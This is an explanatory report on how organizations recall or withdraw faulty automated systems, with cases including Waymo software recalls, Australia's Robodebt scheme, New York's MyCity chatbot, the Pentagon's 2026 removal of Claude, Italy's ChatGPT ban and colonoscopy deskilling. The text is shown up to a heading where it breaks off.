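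The fix may not have worked. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the update, and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry into such incidents in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate. By the measure NHTSA uses for ordinary cars, the recall had a completion rate of 100% once Waymo had finished installing the update, but Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents came after that.

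Waymo reacted faster when it could avoid the danger by staying off certain roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted driving the same day in places where such floods were likely, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. A restriction like this prevents a few rides in bad weather. Keeping the cars away from school buses would have prevented many more, which may explain why Waymo left its cars running in the autumn of 2025.

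In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

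In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which hurt anyone. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and a state official told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrections after May. Waymo soon paused all US freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. At the end of November, the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and there was still no final fix.

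Each of Waymo's returns to the freeway may have looked sensible at the time, because engineers had found a cause and changed the software. Frank Zolin's repeated decisions to continue the Californian database project looked sensible in the same way. After two corrections failed to stop the incidents, Waymo had good reason to demand stronger evidence that a third would work.

Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. If that is even roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road would have left some passengers less safe in whatever they took instead. Waymo kept most of the safety benefit by giving up only freeways, which it could do because the cars could use ordinary streets.

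### What carries over to AI models

A company can only recall products that it can find. Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one runs, so it had no outside owners to notify when it recalled them. An AI developer can trace its direct customers almost as easily, but not hospitals that use its model through a reseller. Published model weights, like tyres, change hands without any register of owners.

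Tracing also requires an accurate record of versions. In 2006, a General Motors engineer approved a stronger ignition switch without giving it a new part number. The switch it replaced could cut the engine and disable the airbags. For years, investigators could not work out why airbags failed to deploy in crashes of older cars but not newer ones. A developer that changes a model without changing its name creates the same problem for a hospital trying to learn when the invented readings began.

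The duty to report is also relevant to AI models. American vehicle manufacturers must give NHTSA a chronology of how they discovered a defect and quarterly counts of the vehicles they have repaired. Outsiders know about the 56 days in the school-bus case because of that duty. Without a similar duty for AI models, a developer can correct a fault in an afternoon and leave no public record of how long it had known about it.

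Regulators can also press for recalls or order them. NHTSA counted 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025 as influenced by its work, and these covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and other items recalled. Manufacturers started most recalls without NHTSA's influence, but they might start fewer if nobody could compel them. Powers to order the withdrawal of AI systems vary by country and type of system.

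Product recalls and AI withdrawals differ in speed. Car manufacturers have trouble reaching the last quarter of owners, while a developer can change or shut down a hosted model for every customer within hours. That speed helps when the model is dangerous, but it also tempts the developer to keep the model running and try another patch. A patch that reaches everyone can still fail, so the completion rate is a poor measure of success for AI, and regulators would need to count how often the fault recurs after the update.

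The owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving it until the repair appointment and arrange a lift for that day. When a developer shuts down a model, all its customers lose the function at once, and many will then look for the same few replacements. The developer could reduce the disruption by shutting the model down in stages, starting with customers who can easily do without it, if the fault is mild enough to leave the others exposed for a few more days.

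## Case collections of abandoned algorithms

Regulators publish lists of the cars and medicines that companies have withdrawn, but few governments publish even a list of the algorithms they use. Researchers studying how organizations stop using harmful algorithms have therefore collected cases themselves, mostly from news reports, court papers and interviews.

### Forty campaigns

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make an organization abandon an algorithm that critics considered harmful. Some of the algorithms used machine learning and others followed hand-written rules. The researchers searched reading lists and three databases of AI incidents, asked activists and academics for cases, and looked for more outside the US and Europe. They chose cases that came from different fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline,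 and stopped when new cases raised no new themes.

The owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms by the time of the study and were still using the rest. The researchers chose cases for variety, so these figures don't give a success rate. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. For example, they counted PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, as abandoned even though some of the dozens of US police departments that used it had kept it.

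Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. In diagnosis, they gather evidence by testing it or requesting records, and in dissemination, they publicize what they find. The fourth phase is a dialogue with the owner, and the fifth is the owner's decision to repair, keep or abandon the system. In the last phase, death, the owner moves on to something else while the people harmed seek redress. Phases can repeat, and some campaigns skip phases.

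People outside a project cannot object to an algorithm until they learn it exists, which can take a long time. Pittsburgh began trying out a predictive-policing algorithm in February 2017 without telling the public, who learned of it 20 months later, in October 2018, when the researchers behind it published an evaluation. Students requested records and later gathered 3,600 signatures. In June 2020 the city said the trial had ended, and in September the city council banned predictive policing.

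The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, abandoned the chatbot Tessa much faster. It had offered Tessa since February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

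Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and some acted quickly after press coverage. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that scored reports of child neglect and abuse. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about such tools and a US senator asked about racial bias.

Campaigns that went through the courts took years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut the budgets that people with disabilities received for care at home. Their legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to win a settlement that restored the original budgets. Courts are slow, but people also tend to sue owners who have already refused to stop using an algorithm, so the owners in these cases were probably unusually stubborn.

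### Why chatbots fell sooner than benefit systems

Johnson and colleagues list seven factors that affect whether and how soon an owner gives up an algorithm:

- whether the people affected use it themselves or are only its subjects
- what the owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the owner announced it in advance
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
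- how ready lawmakers and regulators are to act

They identified these by comparing timelines and did not measure how much each one matters.

A campaign can be harder when the owner wants the outcome that critics consider harmful, which the threshold rule does not anticipate. Some owners adopted an algorithm to cut spending on care or to raise rents, and valued it because human assessors or letting agents had "too much empathy". Better evidence of the cuts or rent increases will not persuade these owners to stop, because they count those effects as benefits.

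The factor most directly related to dependence is what Johnson and colleagues call the "domino effect", in which removing an algorithm from a larger system forces changes in everything that relies on it. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than these embedded algorithms. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. One of them asked the state to turn it off and return to human assessment, but ending its use took three years and a court ruling. Officials then had to rush to set up another process and train people to run it.

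This pattern fits the idea that dependence delays withdrawal, but stand-alone products also tend to be more visible. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can quickly post a screenshot, while a patient whose care hours fall may not know that an algorithm was involved.

Two of the 40 cases help separate the effects of dependence and visibility on how long an algorithm stays in use. In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to adjust the grades that decided university places. Much depended on it, but every student could see the result. After protests, the boards withdrew the grades within days and used teachers' assessments, which they already had. Little depended on Pittsburgh's police trial, but nobody outside knew about it, and it ran for much longer. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that embedded systems can be withdrawn quickly when the harm is obvious and a fallback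 is ready.

It also matters who depends on the system. The eating-disorders charity had just dismissed its helpline staff and planned to direct people to Tessa instead, so it had removed its fallback. It still turned the chatbot off within days. Most of the loss fell on the people who would have called the helpline, and an owner has less reason to delay stopping a system when others bear the loss.

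### Pilots, bans and systems in use

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, asked experts and searched public sources for automated government systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They found 61 cases, of which only 31 involved systems that had been in use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. In the remaining 12, public bodies dropped the system during development or after a trial.

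In half of the 61 cases, officials or politicians doubted that the system worked. Campaigners had criticized the system in 26 cases, investigative or critical journalism played a part in 24, and legal action played a part in 19. These categories overlap. Government reviews or legal challenges contributed to 18 of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, so outside pressure seems to matter more once a system is running.

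Public bodies found it easier to stop using a system when they had planned to evaluate the results. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive-policing system for four years, commissioned an independent evaluation and decided not to continue. Indiana, by contrast, was bound by a contract with its supplier when an automated benefits system failed and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover and other help. The state and the company sued each other.

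Surveys of businesses, by contrast, suggest that organizations drop AI readily, at least while it is experimental. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of those initiatives were experiments. The average company had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before they reached production, and respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. Gartner, a research firm, predicted the same year that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects with AI agents by the end of 2027, mainly because of cost, unclear value and poor risk controls. The forecast does not include an estimate of how many of those projects people will be relying on by then.

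Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared incident records of abandoned AI systems with accounts from people who work on AI. They found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. The 28 people they surveyed described 12 abandoned systems of their own.

| Source of cases | Cases | Dropped after deployment | Most common reason |
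|---|---|---|---|
| Search for cancelled public systems | 61 | 31 | Doubts about effectiveness |
| Public incident database | 91 | 77 | Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy |
| Survey of practitioners | 12 | 1 | Technical problems in development |

The practitioners abandoned only one system at the deployment stage, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. They dropped most of the others while defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model. Nobody depended on those systems yet, so high cancellation rates for pilots are weak evidence of whether an organization would withdraw an AI system that its staff use every day.

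The practitioners also described five systems that their organizations kept developing but, in their view, should have dropped. One respondent had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client preferred to try AI first. Few respondents knew of any formal process for deciding whether to go ahead. The survey had only 28 respondents, recruited through professional networks, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

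Fewer than 5% of the entries in the incident database involved abandonment. The true share may be higher, because Chappidi and Singh searched the field that records the owner's response, and volunteers may not update an old entry when an owner withdraws a system years later. Chappidi and Singh also excluded systems that owners had only suspended temporarily or had changed and kept.

Like the case studies of retired software, these collections leave out most quiet withdrawals. They also leave out harmful systems that nobody has discovered, whose owners are under no pressure to stop using them. Johnson and colleagues searched in English and needed well-documented cases, a requirement that favours sudden public failures and long court battles over anything in between.

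The reasons for withdrawal found in public records are also unreliable. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, of spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online. An owner may prefer to cite cost to avoid admitting fault. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts influence some withdrawals for which owners give other reasons.

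### Robodebt

Official inquiries have documented the slow withdrawal of Australia's Robodebt scheme in unusual detail. The scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare because they had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the software was wrong or face a demand for repayment.

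Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. The software would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, and would treat the student as having hidden that income. The software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the government faced the same choice about whether to stop using it.

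In November 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme was approved, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the scheme's income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Department of Human Services, which developed and ran the scheme, sought legal advice three times in 2015 without asking whether averaging was lawful, the broadcaster SBS reports.

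By the end of 2016, the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 Human Services paused it to make improvements. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) quotes an email from one of the department's lawyers, who recalled telling a colleague that month that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, which does legal work for the whole government.

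The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared four other people.

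In August 2018, a law firm advised Social Services that averaging was unlawful. Lawyers Weekly reports that the department did not tell Human Services. In March 2019, Human Services received its own advice that the scheme was probably unlawful. That year it dropped a woman's A$40,000 debt after she challenged it, which avoided a court ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. Human Services took six weeks to tell Social Services.

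The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, and cancelled the existing ones in 2020. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts about 220,000 reviews of welfare recipients before then and about 929,000 afterwards. If the government had not restarted the scheme after the January 2017 pause, it would have avoided about four-fifths of the reviews and most of the harm.

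Dependence explains little of this delay, since nobody's benefits relied on the scheme and the department had shown that it could pause it. Stopping for good would have cost the government its budgeted savings, which the Royal Commission judged unrealistic, and invited refund claims from everyone who had already paid. The government owed those refunds whether or not it stopped, and each new debt added to the total, so they should not have counted in favour of continuing. But officials could hope that nobody would claim as long as no court had ruled.

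Missing information also mattered, because two departments held separate legal advice that they did not share, and the Ombudsman's favourable report rested partly on misleading answers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that both departments finalize any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. This rule would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft, but it would not make anyone act on it.

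### New York's chatbot

In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's MyCity chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The city had launched the chatbot the previous autumn to answer business owners' questions. Among other errors, it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that the city had to use the technology to improve it.

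It was still online when Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. That month, while looking for savings to close a budget gap, he said he would shut it down. He called it unusable and said it cost around half a million dollars.

By Johnson and colleagues' reasoning, MyCity should have been withdrawn quickly, as Tessa was, because it was a stand-alone chatbot with highly visible faults. The city could also fall back on its own websites, which had the correct rules. Adams had promoted the chatbot as part of his plans for AI, which may have made him reluctant to give it up. But the new mayor also had new budget priorities, so it is unclear from this case whether the chatbot ended because of those priorities or because Adams was no longer in charge.

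### What remains after withdrawal

Switching off an algorithm does not undo its past decisions, and in most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner did not review them. For example, employers did not look again at rejected applications, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. The British exam boards and the Idaho settlement were exceptions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over their lost care, and nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

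The Dutch childcare-benefits affair shows how far such harm can spread and that compensation cannot undo all of it. The tax administration's algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. Many of the families it wrongly accused had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. Frimpong cites Amnesty International as reporting that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases because of the families' financial and administrative troubles. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state promised the families €30,000 each.

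The affair is easily confused with the case of SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud that a court stopped in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy. Johnson and colleagues describe the court's ban and the €30,000 payments as if they concerned the same algorithm.

Frimpong divides what he calls "AI debris" into six kinds, including lost public trust and tainted data, and proposes a question for each that an auditor could answer. For tainted data, the question is whether current records still contain the old system's classifications.

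Tainted records can bring back a fault after a system is withdrawn. Suppose a benefits office switches off a biased fraud detector but leaves its "high risk" labels in people's files. A caseworker who sees the label may look harder for problems and find more of them, and a new system trained on those files would learn the old bias. Altered routines can also continue the bias without any software, if staff keep asking for extra documents from the groups the algorithm used to flag.

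Frimpong's paper is conceptual, and he did not measure how often any of this happens. His claims about the lasting effects of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool are inferences, as he says himself. The Dutch case is much stronger evidence of lasting harm to families, though it is little evidence of tainted records or routines.

He also proposes a withdrawal procedure in which an organization preserves the system's past outputs, checks its records for contamination, offers redress and names someone responsible for what remains. He admits that few organizations would adopt it voluntarily, because they would have to write down evidence that others could use against them. He suggests that regulators or large customers require the procedure and that the law protect honest reports, as it does in aviation. The procedure alone would probably not be enough for officials who had hidden legal advice for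 years.

Johnson and colleagues note that suppliers often go on selling a product after one customer drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police-technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property. A city that cancels such a contract protects its own residents, but unless it publishes its reasons, the next city may have to discover the same faults.

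## What happened when AI was removed suddenly

Collections of abandoned algorithms record whether an owner stopped using a system, but seldom how the work went afterwards. Sudden removals provide some of this evidence. When a government bans an AI product or a supplier's computers fail, users lose access on a date they did not choose, and researchers can compare their work before and after. They can estimate how much people depended on the system from how far the work falls behind and how long it takes to recover.

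### The order to remove Claude

The US Defense Department spent much of 2026 removing Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At the start of the year, Claude was the only leading model on the department's classified networks. A source told CBS News that its main task there was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Programmers used it to write software, and the contractor Palantir had built it into Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets.

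Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that one court has since ruled against and another has upheld (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

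The dispute was over contract terms, not misbehaviour by Claude, so it shows how long leaving can take but not how willing an institution is to leave a faulty system. The department's leaders had no wish to defend the original purchase. Before the order, one senior official told Axios that disentangling would be an "enormous pain" and that the company would be punished for it (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Because the leaders were so eager to leave, any delay must come from something other than their own escalation of commitment.

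### What made leaving slow

People familiar with the dispute expected that replacing Claude would take at least three months and possibly more than twelve, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The Pentagon could not make a firm estimate because it did not know how much it used Claude, and was asking its commands to find out.

Installing a different model was simple, according to a source close to Palantir in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, the head of a security company that sells to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, because its developers had used Claude to create many of the platform's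 prompts and automated workflows.

*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) describes daily work in the first weeks, based on Reuters interviews with staff and contractors. Some people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had made for sorting data. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

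These people spoke anonymously, and many of them preferred Claude, so they may have exaggerated how much they needed it. Users can also be wrong about how much a tool helps. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the research organization METR in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to measure dependence by what people produce rather than by how much they say they would miss a tool.

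Users who switch models may also miss the new model's mistakes. People who work with one model for months learn which of its answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that users may keep checking for Claude's mistakes after a switch, while the new model makes different ones. A hospital that changes its triage model overnight would have the same problem, even if the new model made fewer mistakes overall.

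Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it uses sends requests to Anthropic. On 9 July, more than four months after the order, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still asking its contractors to look for Claude in their systems and report by 1 August.

### Seven months to finish

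The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but on 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days, which moved the date to 2 September. Her almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. These delays look more bureaucratic than technical.

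Davies also let units apply for exemptions to keep Claude for critical national security work if they had "no viable alternative" (Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in its operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In April, the National Security Agency, part of the department, was using a newer and more powerful Anthropic model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

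On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain what the 90% was a share of. If it was a share of users or requests, the remaining 10% could have included the systems hardest to change.

According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October, just over seven months after the order, that the department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. But 5 October is only 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the revised one. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month and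 notes that nobody has explained it.

Maven seems to have moved earlier than some other systems. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", though he had an interest in making the exit look quick. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel had already said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

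The work probably required less than seven months, because staff stalled and offices waited for instructions. An organization with six months to leave also has little reason to finish in two. But few organizations could put as much money and authority behind changing suppliers, or have several of the world's largest AI companies competing to help.

Those seven months were the time needed for an orderly replacement. If Claude had begun inventing intelligence reports, the department could have suspended it much sooner and accepted slower work, as the staff who returned to Excel did. How much slower the whole department would have become is unknown, and the loss of speed would make a commander hesitate to suspend a faulty model during a war.

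### The lesson about relying on one model

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's sole reliance on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute, because the leading company changes so often (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was thinking of a supplier that falls behind, but a second model would also help if the first one misbehaved.

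He said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Some of that improvement may reflect seven months of progress across the industry, and the department would have had better models too if it had kept Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the switch.

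The State Department had already prepared for a switch by designing its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models. In March it moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, whose training data ended 13 months earlier than Claude's (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Having a fallback kept the service running, but employees had to use an older model, at least for a time.

Other civilian agencies also stopped using Claude faster than the Pentagon. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes the first days of their withdrawal. A Treasury spokesman said that roughly 100 engineers who had used Claude for coding moved "easily" to OpenAI and Google products. The Office of Personnel Management stopped shortly after the president's announcement and expected no effect on its work, because it had only been trying Claude out. NASA had one Claude-based chatbot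 in a pilot and another planned, with no obvious replacement ready, but said it would meet a six-month deadline.

The health department immediately switched off its staff's access to Claude, then told its divisions to work out what depended on Anthropic before replacing anything. This sequence makes sense when a fault is serious, provided that staff can work without the system during the review. These agencies were describing their own compliance with a presidential order, so they had reason to make it sound painless. Still, their accounts fit the pattern in the evidence on pilots and embedded algorithms, where a separate tool with close substitutes is easier to stop using than one that other systems rely on.

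### Italy's ban and service outages

Italy provides a cleaner comparison between people who lost an AI system and people who kept it. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access four weeks later, on 28 April.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to remove the effect of anything that happened across Europe that week. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

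Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting round internet restrictions, so some programmers probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT. The quick recovery therefore may not mean that they needed it only a little. A company that withdraws a dangerous model could see a similar recovery if employees keep using the model through personal accounts.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and got a different result. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's wrong answers. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and few companies had rebuilt their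 work around it, so neither estimate is a good guide to how much programmers would lose today.

Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often, which gives researchers many interruptions to compare. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, which fits the idea that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

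This is evidence that some investors depended on the service, but trading volume does not show whether they made worse decisions without it. During a short outage, people can postpone work instead of finding another way to do it, so someone who cannot get a summary of a company's results may wait until the afternoon.

### Doctors working without AI

In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy that examined the skill of the doctors who would have to take over if an AI were withdrawn. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

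Before they used AI regularly, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (uncertainty range about 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

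The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have found fewer growths because they were rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skills in three months.

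In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Unless the AI made them worse, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed, which could also explain part of the six-point fall in the detection rate without AI.

If the loss of attention is real, an organization may overestimate how well it can work without the AI, even when it has kept all its staff. These doctors may have become worse at working unaided even though they had not stopped doing it, whereas the Finnish accountants had stopped before their firm removed the software. The study doesn't show how long doctors would take to recover if the AI were removed permanently. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for months after removing it, ideally choosing at random which centres lost it first.

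### Companies that brought people back

A company that has dismissed the staff who used to do the AI's work may have no fallback. Rohde argues that AI output can hide this loss, because managers see the work getting done and assume they no longer need the skills behind it. They may also hire fewer beginners, which leaves fewer people to become experts. The argument is conceptual, but a few companies have found that they cut too many jobs.

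Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it did not withdraw the assistant.

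In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs, and let the staff stay in their roles.

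Little public information exists on what these reversals cost. The bank could act quickly because the people it needed had barely left, while Klarna had to recruit. A company that waits a year or two may find that its former staff have other jobs and that new staff need training. In a 2025 survey for Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. These figures don't show how many companies rehired, and Orgvue benefits from the impression that companies plan badly.

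### Why short outages understate the cost

The time people take to recover seems to depend heavily on what they can use instead:

| What people lost | What they used instead | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Probably ChatGPT itself, by getting round the ban | About two working days, on the first estimate |
| Claude for Treasury programmers | Rival coding tools | Days, according to the department |
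| Claude in StateChat | An older OpenAI model | Weeks at most, with older training data |
| Claude across the Pentagon | Other models, after approval and rebuilding | Just over seven months to complete the switch |
| The Finnish firm's accounting software | Staff who relearned the work | About two years |

These times measure different things. The Italian figure is for programmers' output, while the Pentagon's is for finishing a replacement. Much of the department may have been working normally long before October. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the fallback's quality from the effects of the organization's size and secrecy. Still, it suggests that an AI system's capability alone would not be enough to predict how long an organization needs to replace it.

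Most of the losses from permanently removing an AI system don't occur in a short outage. Suppose a ban halves a team's output for two days, until its members find a way round it, so the team loses one day's work. If it instead had to replace the system permanently and was 5% less productive for a year of 250 working days, it would lose 12.5 days' work. It would also have to buy new software and get security approval for it. Teams don't take these steps during an outage because everyone expects the system to come back.

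Losses during an outage can also exaggerate the daily loss from withdrawing a system permanently. People who lose a system for good have time to learn another one, hire colleagues or drop tasks that were never worth doing, so their output may recover after a sharp initial fall. Multiplying the first day's loss by 250 working days would then greatly overstate the annual harm.

Some dependence shows only when a particular task is due. Turning off the old software for a day would probably not have exposed the Finnish firm's problem, because its accountants needed to record the missing differences only once a year.

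## How AI companies have withdrawn, restored and shelved models

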